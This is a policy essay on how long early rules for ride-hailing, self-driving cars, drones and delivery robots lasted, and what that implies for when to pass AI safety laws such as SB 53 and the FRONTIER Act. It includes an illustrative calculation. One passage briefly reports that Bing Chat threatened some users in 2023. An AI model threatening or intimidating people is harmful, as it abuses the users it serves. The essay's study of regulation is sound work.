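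If public backlash caused reversals, we would expect them within months of a well-publicised incident, but the table shows none that soon. Congress repealed the hobby drone exemption almost four years after a drone crashed on the White House lawn, in an aviation bill that few voters followed. California's legislature responded to the Cruise collision about a year later, adding duties but leaving the permission in place. Chicago let robots into more neighbourhoods within months of the viral video.

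Officials acted quickly against individual companies. Arizona suspended Uber's testing and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, each within a month of a crash. Backlash seems to fall on the company at fault, while its competitors keep their permission to operate.

Lock-in describes which rules lasted better than it explains why. The theory is that a rule lasts when investment, customers and jobs come to depend on it. Yet Pennsylvania's robot law has survived with few customers to defend it, while drone hobbyists lost their exemption after hundreds of thousands of them had registered. If the number of people with something to lose decided which rules lasted, the drone exemption should have outlasted the robot law. The robot law probably survived because keeping a law takes no effort, while repealing one takes a majority willing to spend time on it.

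### Preemption of cities

Most states that legalised ride-hailing also took power away from cities, where much of the opposition was. Austin and New York City both had bitter disputes with Uber in 2015, and both city governments wanted tighter rules. Texas voided Austin's rules in 2017, but New York City had kept most of its power and limited the number of ride-hailing cars in 2018.

Sidewalk robots, by contrast, have lasted both with and without preemption. Pennsylvania's law stops Philadelphia from regulating them, while Chicago can end its pilot. Both cities still have robots despite angry residents and unflattering news coverage. Preemption seems to decide the outcome only where a city government has already decided to restrict a technology, as Austin's had and Chicago's has not.

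### Organised users

Uber could ask its riders to lobby for it, but this did not always protect it. New York City's first attempt at a cap failed and its second, in 2018, succeeded, even though the company and the kind of riders were the same. The difference was that the coalition opposing Uber had changed. The hobby drone exemption followed a similar course. Model flyers had no organised opposition in 2012, but by 2018 they faced the FAA, the security agencies and part of the drone industry.

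In both pairs, the number of users had grown by the time the rule ended, so the arrival of organised opponents explains the change better than a loss of users would. This would also explain why Pennsylvania's robot law is safe for now, since the robots have few devoted users but nobody has yet campaigned seriously against them in the state capital. Two pairs are thin evidence, though, and in both, government officials also wanted the change.

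### The form of the rule

Arizona kept its executive order after Herzberg's death, even though an executive order should be the easiest kind of rule to reverse, and legislators then wrote the permission into statute. California responded much more strongly after a Cruise car dragged a woman, who survived, so the severity of the harm cannot explain the difference.

Delegated authority matters only if an agency is willing to use it. California's DMV acted mostly under powers it had held since 2012, whereas Arizona's transport department could have written more rules but chose not to. The DMV had also concluded that Cruise misrepresented what happened, which no Arizona official said of Uber.

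Hobby and commercial drones are easier to compare, because the same agency oversaw the same aircraft in the same airspace. The FAA could adjust its rules for commercial pilots in steps, but Congress had barred it from writing any for hobbyists and eventually repealed that exemption entirely.

A rigid rule may therefore be more likely to end suddenly, though two cases count against this. Texas also barred its agencies from regulating self-driving cars, and legislators amended that law but kept the permission. California's Proposition 22, which takes a seven-eighths vote to amend, has stood for six years. The Texas case differs in that the FAA had spent years pressing for power over hobbyists, while there is little sign that any Texas agency was asking for power over robotaxis.

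In finance, too, an agency moved faster than a legislature. *Regulatory lags for New Technology*, a set of notes from 2013, discusses high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. On May 6, 2010, share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. By June 10 the Securities and Exchange Commission had published rules that pause trading in many large companies' shares if the price moves 10% in five minutes. Three years later Congress had still not passed a law on the subject. The notes estimate the lag between a new technology and its regulation at more than five years for high-frequency trading and about 30 for computer hacking. These are one writer's rough guesses, but they suggest that the long gaps in the table are not unusual.

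### Who is harmed

Lawmakers tightened nine of the 12 rules. In five of those cases, the main issue was the pay or status of ride-hailing drivers, who had the support of the Teamsters, the New York Taxi Workers Alliance and other groups. Harm to pedestrians led to fewer of the changes, even though pedestrians never agreed to share the road with test cars.

Passengers had less help. Colorado took 12 years to make companies investigate riders' complaints promptly, and in most places people who were assaulted have had to rely on the courts. California's 2025 deal gave drivers, who had unions to speak for them, the right to bargain, but it also reduced insurance cover that protects both drivers and passengers.

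Bystanders won the most protection when they worked for the government. California and Texas both added rules to keep driverless cars out of the way of fire and police crews, whose chiefs can take complaints directly to the mayor. Disabled pedestrians in Toronto had similar access through the city's accessibility committee, and the council banned delivery robots. In Pittsburgh, a wheelchair user's complaint did not stop the state from legalising them.

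Whether the people hurt had an organisation seems to have mattered more than how badly they were hurt. Pay may also be easier to regulate, because a legislature can set a minimum wage in one sentence, while preventing rare crashes takes technical rules that few legislators could write.

### How long laws usually last

Larger studies help to show whether these 12 rules are typical. In *How long do policy changes matter*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff studies more than 800 state policies that American voters have narrowly approved or rejected since 1900. He uses a method called regression discontinuity, comparing measures within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A measure that wins 50.5% of the vote and one that wins 49.5% probably had much the same public support, so later differences between the two groups should come mostly from whether the measures passed.

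After 100 years, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. Many of the rejected policies passed later, mostly in the first few decades. The pattern was similar in smaller samples of ordinary legislation and of referendums in other countries.

His explanation is that interest in a policy peaks around the vote and then falls, so hardly anyone tries to undo the result. He found no evidence that policies build their own support over time, which counts against the idea that they become locked in through habit and investment. Policies lasted less well if they directly affected more people or had more news coverage before the election campaign, though he does not think attention makes a dramatic difference.

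On this account, a rule made with little public attention lasts while attention stays low, and attention returns when the technology reaches millions of people. New York City's ride-hailing rules and the hobby drone exemption both fit. Proposition 22 does not, since it passed amid enormous publicity and still stands, though six years is a short time to judge by.

Federal programmes look much less secure. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell examined all 2,059 that the government established between 1971 and 2003 and found high rates of cuts, changes and elimination, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. The rates were higher when control of Congress switched parties, and eliminations spiked in the first year of the Reagan administration.

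The two findings are compatible. Most federal programmes need money, and Congress votes on spending every year, which gives their opponents regular chances to attack them. Allowing driverless cars costs the state almost nothing and requires no annual vote. This is a reason to expect permissive rules to last longer than most government programmes, whatever the merits of the technology.

Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that conditions at the time of passage affected how soon Congress amended significant laws. Congress was more likely to amend a law early if control of the government had been split between the parties when it passed, or if the House and Senate had been far apart ideologically. Diverse coalitions wrote less durable laws than strong, unified ones, which could protect their policies from later change.

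The hobby drone exemption fits Maltzman and Shipan's finding that laws passed under divided government are more likely to be amended. A Republican House and a Democratic Senate passed it in 2012, and Congress changed it in 2017 and repealed it in 2018. Texas and Arizona passed their self-driving laws with Republicans in full control, and both permissions stand. Ride-hailing bills usually won votes from both parties, and many of the laws later gained duties. This loosely fits the finding too, because Maltzman and Shipan count amendments that strengthen a law as well as those that weaken it. But their study covers Congress, and most of the rules in the table are state or city ones.

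A rule's effect can change while its text stays the same, if nobody updates it as circumstances change. The political scientists Galvin and Hacker call this "policy drift". The hobby exemption drifted once beginners could buy camera drones, and Arizona's permission now supports a commercial taxi fleet as well as test cars. A rule marked "kept" in the table may therefore now permit much more than its authors intended.

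### Laws passed after crises

Most research on lawmaking after a shock concerns finance. The law professor Roberta Romano calls it an "iron law" that Congress always responds to a financial crisis by adding regulation, which then proves very hard to remove. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, she argues that legislators act before they know what went wrong, so they adopt ready-made ideas that fit the problem badly.

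Romano (2024), in *Empirical Foundations of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, tested the claim on 25 major American banking laws. She classed ten as crisis laws because Congress passed them during or within two years after the Great Depression, the savings and loan crisis of 1984 to 1991 or the financial crisis of 2007 to 2010. She then counted the words that bind firms, such as "must", in federal banking regulations.

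In the year after a crisis law, the number of binding words grew by an average of 17%, compared with 3% after other banking laws. Over two years, the figures were 26% and 10%. The one-year comparison rests on six crisis laws and 11 others, because it excludes laws that came too close together to separate. The savings and loan crisis had a much smaller effect than the other two crises, although it cost taxpayers more than the crisis of 2007 to 2010.

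John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, thinks the effects of crisis laws fade. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) argues that the financial industry normally gets its way because investors are scattered and badly organised. A crisis lets ambitious politicians organise those investors for long enough to pass a law. Once the public loses interest, regulators carry out the law half-heartedly, enforcement weakens and legislators eventually cut it back. He calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Coffee (2018) wrote that American financial rules had moved almost entirely towards deregulation since 2012, two years after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in response to the financial crisis.

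Romano and Coffee may both be right, because they measure different things. Romano concedes that counting words misses lax enforcement, so the rule book can grow while regulators enforce it less. The federal crash-reporting order for self-driving cars is a small example of Coffee's cycle, since it remained in force after the change of administration, but with much lighter duties. California's self-driving rules are a counterexample, because the DMV tightened them in April 2026, two and a half years after the Cruise collision, and used its new powers against Waymo in November.

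Coffee expects industry to regain control once attention fades, but *After Dodd-Frank* disputes that this is inevitable. It finds that the fate of recent American financial reforms depended on expertise and new organisations, particularly small advocacy groups, which theories of business power leave out. The ride-hailing cases support this in part. When Seattle's bargaining law failed in court, union lawyers in Massachusetts spent years working on one for their state, long after most people had stopped following the subject.

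As a remedy, Romano proposes sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013) explains that these would let legislators reconsider the law once the immediate pressure has passed. Expiry dates can equally help people who want stricter rules, as they did when Uber's London licences ran out.

*Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) collects ten case studies of how governments in the United States, Europe and Japan responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. The responses ranged from cosmetic gestures that hid inaction to reorganising whole agencies and tightening standards. The book recommends permanent expert bodies that investigate disasters and propose reforms. The National Transportation Safety Board already does this for American transport, but Arizona did not adopt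 its recommendation after Herzberg's death, which suggests that a good investigation changes little where elected officials are content with the existing rule.

The book's concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (2017), says that the editors chose cases in which some change had followed a disaster. It names mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as crises that arguably brought no significant new regulation in the United States, and the Acid Rain Program of 1990 as a major regulation that no crisis prompted. The same warning applies to Romano's work, because a study that starts from major laws, or from disasters that led to laws, will make shocks look more powerful than they are. Herzberg's death would probably not have appeared in either kind of study.

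### Weaknesses of the comparison

These 12 rules are too few for statistical analysis, and they are not independent. Most state ride-hailing laws copied the category that California created in 2013, and the companies helped write many of them, so the six ride-hailing rules are closer to two or three separate cases. All 12 rules are American, and Uber's experience in Germany was quite different.

Every technology in the table also succeeded enough to attract opposition. Nobody bothers to repeal a permissive rule for a product that failed. The laws that FedEx and Amazon backed outlasted the companies' delivery robots, but that is little evidence of how well those laws would withstand opposition. The table also omits technologies that officials stopped at the start, as Toronto did with sidewalk robots.

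The evidence on salience is loose, consisting mostly of petitions, news stories, ballot results and companies' spending on lobbying, which are hard to compare across states. Hindsight can also distort it, since an incident looks more important once a law has followed. A better test would count local headlines about each technology by year, as DeLeo and colleagues did with national coverage of epidemics, and identify the peaks before looking at what legislators did.

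Many of the events coincided with elections or lobbying. Californians voted on Proposition 22 on the day of the 2020 presidential election, after a very expensive campaign. Congress repealed the drone exemption a month before the 2018 midterms. The Texas law of 2025 followed both complaints from Austin and requests from the companies. A comparison of a dozen cases cannot separate these influences.

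The rules are also recent. Freitas-Groff could track some policies for a century, but the oldest rules in the table date from 2012. Pennsylvania's robots have been controversial in Philadelphia for less than a year, so the state legislature has had little time to respond.

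## When to legislate on AI safety: the arguments tested against the cases

People who want AI safety laws have to decide when to push for them before more evidence is available. They disagree mostly about whether to avoid public attention until a law has passed or to raise it first. The older technologies offer evidence on both plans, but they are an imperfect comparison. Early ride-hailing and self-driving laws mainly gave companies permission to operate, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act placed duties on companies that were already free to build AI. The nearest AI equivalent of a permissive early rule would be a mild federal law that stopped the states from passing anything stricter.

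### The case for quiet negotiation

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks lawmakers are more likely to get frontier AI rules right when the public is paying little attention. In April 2026 Leicht argued in *Seductive Salience* that once voters care strongly about some effect of AI, policy on it starts to depend on the national mood. If unemployment rises for any reason, people who have heard about AI taking jobs will blame AI. Politicians also fit the issue into arguments they were already making. Bernie Sanders, a long-time critic of large corporations, did this when he took up the idea of a pause.

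Leicht accepts that some policies need public pressure, such as large-scale redistribution for workers displaced by AI, which Congress would never quietly agree to. But he thinks frontier safety needs precision, because a rule that is nearly right can do more harm than good. A heavy-handed law might lead companies to use their best models only internally, where the public has less influence over them. He wants industry and safety groups to spend their money on keeping politicians from fighting over the subject, so that they have room to compromise.

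The obvious objection to Leicht's proposal is that it would delay the public's say over a technology that affects everyone. He says the concern keeps him awake. He replies that elected representatives are entitled to try to work out a solution during their term, and that voters can then judge the result. He would give the representatives at least until the run-up to the 2028 presidential election.

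Ride-hailing gives some reason to doubt that voters will get this chance. Florida and Texas weakened drivers' claims to employee status in 2017 with no public discussion that Borkholder and colleagues could find. Voters could have punished those legislators later, but few knew what had happened. Austin's voters did vote on fingerprint checks, but the state legislature overrode them a year later.

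A second objection is that quiet politics favours industry, as Culpepper's theory predicts. New York's RAISE Act lost its strictest parts in negotiations with the governor. Leicht replies that AI safety groups, unlike the small charities that once fought tobacco companies, have money, policy experts and allies in Washington. The older cases partly support him. Model aircraft hobbyists won their exemption in 2012 because they were the only organised group interested in it, and California's motor vehicle department kept its safety case requirement in 2026 despite the industry's objections. Leicht's plan therefore depends on safety groups being as well organised as the companies.

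Even then, the plan may work only for mild laws. In 2025 Leicht wrote in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that quiet deals need policies that cost little, because one party can gain by publicly calling a costly policy partisan. SB 53 required little of leading companies that they were not already doing. A law that could stop a company from releasing a model would be much harder to keep quiet.

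### The case for raising attention first

Many safety campaigners say that useful measures, such as outside testing and incident reporting, have been known for years, and that political will is lacking. They think that competing companies will not adopt expensive precautions on their own, and that few officials understand how serious the risks could be. On this view, safety groups should put less effort into research and more into persuading politicians and the public.

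Leicht calls this a rational response if companies oppose every compromise, but he objects that attention makes the outcome less predictable. In his account, campaigners helped interest Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in AI safety, and the result was a proposal so poorly designed that its own supporters mainly defended the message it sent.

Public attention has clearly helped people block measures, such as the proposed ban on state AI rules that the Senate rejected in 2025, and Leicht himself considers such fights a good use of public pressure. It has less often produced new rules. Most drivers fear self-driving cars, but Arizona and Texas kept their permissive laws, and Uber and Lyft won Proposition 22 despite the publicity.

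New York City's cap on ride-hailing cars is the campaigners' best example. It passed after drivers' suicides shocked the city, but drivers' groups and unions also had a specific demand, and the city council had the power to grant it. General unease about AI is more like drivers' fear of self-driving cars. Campaigners could answer that they propose to turn this unease into an organised demand, and the New York case suggests that this can succeed.

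The elections of November 2026 support a more modest version of their claim. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), written the morning after, reported that AI had not decided most people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Hashim still expected Congress to pass a strong AI law in early 2027, because Democrats had won so heavily. His early count gave them as many as 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills. President Trump would still have to sign the law, and Hashim's reasons for thinking he might are largely guesses about Trump's mood after a defeat.

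### The case for taking a narrow law now

In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025), law professor Peter Salib defended the RAISE Act while it awaited Governor Hochul's decision. He was puzzled that writers who feared an AI disaster kept opposing the bills meant to prevent one. One of them, Kevin Frazier, had objected that terms such as "appropriate" safeguards were vague, that the state's attorney general lacked the resources to enforce the act well, and that there might be too few independent auditors.

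Salib answered that these complaints apply to almost any law. A broad standard can be an advantage when nobody yet knows the best precautions, since each company can choose the ones that suit it. Critics therefore needed to show that a better bill was likely to pass, and he saw no sign of one in Congress. He also rejected the argument that state laws would create a confusing patchwork. There were no state laws on catastrophic AI risk at the time, so the first could not conflict with another, and later states could copy it. If they wrote bad laws instead, Congress could override them.

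Salib was right about copying. New York's final act closely follows California's SB 53, and Congress has still not passed a safety law. But Hochul's amendments removed the strictest rule in the bill he defended. He also did not foresee that the Trump administration, which he described as strongly opposed to AI safety regulation, would force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 without a new law.

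The main argument against a weak early law is that it reduces the pressure for a strong one. Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047. His 2023 veto of a driverless truck bill is an example, because it relied on the 2012 law.

Most of the older cases suggest the opposite. Lawmakers later tightened nine of the 12 early rules compared above. Freitas-Groff finds that policies which barely pass usually last, and this is another reason to pass a law even by a narrow margin.

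Leicht worries instead that early wins can be "poisoned". If safety groups support a clumsy state law, their opponents can use its worst effects against every later proposal. Nothing like this has happened with SB 53, but the law is new and requires little.

Narrow laws can also win votes from people who want them for different reasons. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) recommended this approach, which lawyers call an incompletely theorized agreement. People agree on a measure and set aside their disagreement about the theory behind it, as governments did when they adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Stix and Maas were writing before AI was a national issue, when researchers were divided between those concerned with present harms and those concerned with more advanced systems. They warned that the field would become more rigid as public perceptions and interests settled.

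Idaho's law on risk-assessment software in the courts was this kind of agreement, since bail insurers and people worried about racial bias both had reasons to want it. But Maltzman and Shipan found that diverse coalitions tend to write less durable laws, so supporters of a compromise that passes easily may have to defend it sooner.

### The case for waiting for results

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, draws almost the opposite lesson from the self-driving bills that Congress failed to pass. R Street's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, by Frazier and Adam Thierer, points out that more than 278,000 people died in traffic crashes from 2018 to 2024. Frazier and Thierer accept that the bills would not have prevented all these deaths, but argue that introducing self-driving cars sooner would have saved many lives. Their rule for AI is that "real-world results,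 not speculative fears, must dictate governance". They want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading models.

They are right that delay can lead to deaths, and that the victims of a delay are harder to see than the victims of a crash. But they overstate what the failed bills would have changed. Waymo expanded without them, and for most of those seven years no company was ready to replace many human drivers. The argument also applies much better to laws that would hold back useful products than to SB 53, which gives nobody the power to delay a model.

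Judging by results requires someone to collect them. Texas, for example, could not check Cruise's safety claims in 2023. State laws now require the largest AI developers to report serious incidents. If Congress barred states from regulating AI development and did not create its own reporting system, officials would have fewer results to judge.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make a broader version of this objection in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argue that demanding strong evidence before acting can stop governments from obtaining it, because companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. They also describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation.

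A good safety record can mislead when the harm is rare and very large. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, which completed nine successful flights before the 1986 disaster. Cars crash often enough for Waymo to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers, but lawmakers have no similar count of AI catastrophes to wait for.

Casper and colleagues propose starting with process rules, which require companies to assess, document and report risks without telling them how to build their systems. They list 15 goals for such rules and find that seven jurisdictions, including the EU, China and the United States, could all do more to meet them.

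An agency can still collect the wrong evidence under process rules, as California did with its disengagement reports, so it should also be able to change what it asks for.

### The case for having a draft ready

Some advocates accept that a strong law may need a disaster to pass, and want the text written beforehand. Public attention fades quickly after an incident, and legislators tend to use whatever proposal is available. Romano sees this as a fault of crisis laws, but these advocates see it as a reason to have a good draft ready.

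Without a bill ready, a state may not legislate after a death. In Arizona, the National Transportation Safety Board's advice to the state came 20 months after Elaine Herzberg's death, and the legislature did not follow it. In Massachusetts, union lawyers had a bargaining law for drivers ready, and voters approved it within months of the settlement over drivers' status.

Leicht pointed out the main weakness of this plan in his 2025 essay. AI could go well until it goes very badly, so a useful warning may never come, or the first accident may be a catastrophe. Events can also mislead people, as the New Jersey drone sightings did, so a good draft law could pass after an incident it does not fit.

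Drafting a bill takes little effort, however, and does not have to wait for a disaster. In January 2026 Leicht predicted a brief opening for legislation after the midterm elections, which would close late in 2027 as presidential candidates began to campaign. A candidate who plans to run on an issue has a reason to leave it unresolved. In *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, an August interview with ChinaTalk, he expected politicians of both parties to enter 2027 feeling that they had to do something. They will probably choose a bill that somebody has already written.

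### An illustrative calculation

Simple arithmetic can illustrate the choice between a weak law now and the chance of a strong one later. The numbers below are invented. A full-strength law is worth 1, and a weaker law is worth a fraction of that.

- *w* is the value of the weak early law.
- *a* is the weight on the period before salience rises, and 1 − *a* is the weight on the period after.
- *p* is the chance that lawmakers later bring the weak law up to full strength.
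- *q* is the chance that they pass a full-strength law later if they passed nothing early.

If lawmakers act now, they have the weak law throughout the first period. In the second they have a full-strength law with probability *p*, and otherwise still have the weak one. Acting now is therefore worth

*a* × *w* + (1 − *a*) × (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *w*)

If they wait, they have no law in the first period and a full-strength law with probability *q* in the second, which is worth (1 − *a*) × *q*.

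Suppose *w* is 0.3, *a* is 0.4, *p* is 0.4 and *q* is 0.6. Acting now is worth 0.12 for the first period and 0.6 × 0.58 = 0.348 for the second, a total of 0.468. Waiting is worth 0.36, so acting now is better.

If the early law comes with preemption that makes strengthening it very difficult, so that *p* falls to 0.05, acting now is worth only 0.321 and waiting is better. With the other numbers unchanged, the two options are equal when *p* is about 0.14.

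The older cases give only a rough idea of the real values. Most of the changes lawmakers made were modest, and the median change took eight years. A *p* of 0.4 may therefore be too high if "full strength" means something like SB 1047. A *q* of 0.6 may also be too high, since fewer than 40% of the narrowly rejected policies in Freitas-Groff's study were in force a century later. If *q* were 0.4, waiting would be worth 0.24, less than the weak law is worth even if nobody ever improves it.

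Experts consulted for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI policy, thought governments were rather unlikely to restrict the development of larger models much for safety reasons, which would also make *q* low. But conditions in the United States have moved in favour of waiting. In November 2025, Leicht's *The Night Before Preemption* described an industry running out of time and safety advocates who thought delay would help them. Congress has since failed to pass preemption, and the elections went the way those advocates hoped.

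The calculation also assumes that waiting produces either a strong law or no law. A failed campaign for a strong law could still end in a weak one. Counting that possibility raises the value of waiting from 0.36 to 0.432, so the early law is the better choice only if *p* is at least 0.31.

Preemption weakens the case for acting early only when it is part of the early law itself. If Congress overrides the states whether or not they acted early, a state that waited will be blocked too, so *q* falls along with *p*. The second result is therefore a reason for caution about a federal bargain, but it gives little reason to oppose a state law such as SB 53.

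Leicht has proposed such a bargain, in which safety groups would accept broader preemption of state AI laws in return for narrow federal rules on frontier models. With these numbers and a *p* of 0.05, the federal law would need a *w* of about 0.34 to beat waiting. To match an early law without preemption, it would need a *w* of about 0.45, which is 1.5 times that of the weak law in the example.

### Where AI differs from cars and drones

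The harms in the older cases were serious but limited. Arizona could still have changed its rules the day after Herzberg's death. For some AI harms, a rule change may come too late, for instance if someone steals a dangerous model and copies it. The calculation is poorly suited to such harms because it treats a strong later law as making up for an earlier bad period.

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments could also lose the ability to act, even if they want to. Most AI chips are in US data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing quickly, which would make a future limit harder to enforce. Companies are also trying to automate AI research, which could put it beyond governments' control. Nobody knows how many chips abroad would be too many, so the paper recommends acting early to keep options open. This is a stronger reason for early action than anything in the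 ride-hailing record, where officials could always have imposed a rule on Uber if they had been willing to face opposition from its riders. But the argument is about keeping the power to restrain AI at all, which a transparency law like SB 53 does little to preserve.

AI also changes much faster than cars. Salib noted that large language models took about four years to go from useless curiosities to elite programmers, half the time lawmakers typically took to tighten the rules in the older cases. In the example, faster change raises *a* because more of what matters happens before salience rises. If *a* were 0.5 instead of 0.4, the early law would be better even with preemption, at about 0.32 compared with 0.30.

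Speed also makes early laws go out of date. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) warns that prescriptive mandates can fix early assumptions in law and limit experimentation. SB 53's main duties depend on how much computing power a company used to train its model, which may become a poor guide to danger. But taking longer does not guarantee a better result. One expert in *Governing rapid technological change* observed that the EU's AI Act took several years to draft and that many people still thought it rushed.

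Harm from a robotaxi is also easier to see than harm from frontier AI. Residents filmed Waymo's cars and cameras on school buses recorded the cars' violations, but the public can't see how a company uses a model internally. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) makes a similar point about AI in critical infrastructure, where people may notice a problem only after it has done significant damage. Local complaints produced much of the pressure for rules on self-driving cars, but frontier AI may not prompt many complaints until something has gone badly wrong.

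AI should be easier to regulate than drones in one respect. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a new duty does not have to reach hundreds of thousands of people, whereas drone registration did.

### Design choices for an early law

An early law is less risky if lawmakers can correct it later. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends treating AI policies as provisional and including, from the start, ways to revise or withdraw them, partly because early measures can set a course that is hard for later regulation to change. Lawmakers have three common ways to do this.

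| Design choice | Older example | AI example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date (sunset clause) | Uber's London licences | Three-year limit on preemption in a House draft | A useful duty may lapse |
| Delegated authority | California's DMV and self-driving cars | Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act | The agency may loosen the rules |
| Federal or state floor that others may exceed | New York City's power over ride-hailing | State laws, while Congress has not preempted them | Companies may face conflicting rules |

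The effect of an expiry date depends on what expires. Uber's expiring licences strengthened London's regulator, but if a safety duty expires, companies opposed to it can wait for it to end. An advocate of strict rules would therefore put the expiry date on preemption and make the safety duties permanent.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would preempt state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The three-year limit is better than the indefinite ban on state rules that senators opposed in the 2017 self-driving bill. But three years is most of the period in which Salib saw language models transformed. Congress could also renew the ban with little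 debate, especially if the companies had organised to keep it and their opponents had moved on.

Delegated authority lets officials respond without a new law. Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let a cabinet secretary issue emergency orders against a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, a company could demand a fast hearing where the secretary would have to justify the order. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and Congress would receive a copy of every order.

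This would be a much stronger power than anything in SB 53, and more open than the Commerce Department's use of export controls in June. It would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on those grounds, so if a secretary did not want to act, no other part of the federal government could. Agencies sometimes leave such powers unused, as Arizona's transport department did.

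If an agency is unwilling to act, a law that sets only a minimum standard lets another government go further. New York City, for example, could set minimum pay for ride-hailing drivers because the state had left it the power to do so. For AI, the equivalent would be a federal minimum that states could exceed.

The bills in Congress mostly take the opposite approach. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new substantive duties on developers to prevent frontier AI catastrophes. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the preemption language in that House draft could override three existing state laws on frontier developers. Both measures will expire with this Congress in January, but drafters of later bills could reuse their text.

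Companies object that a federal floor would leave them with up to 50 sets of rules. That would be a problem if states wrote incompatible laws, but so far New York has mostly copied California. A federal law could also bar only the state rules that conflict with its own, such as a different deadline for the same incident report, and let states require things Congress had not considered.
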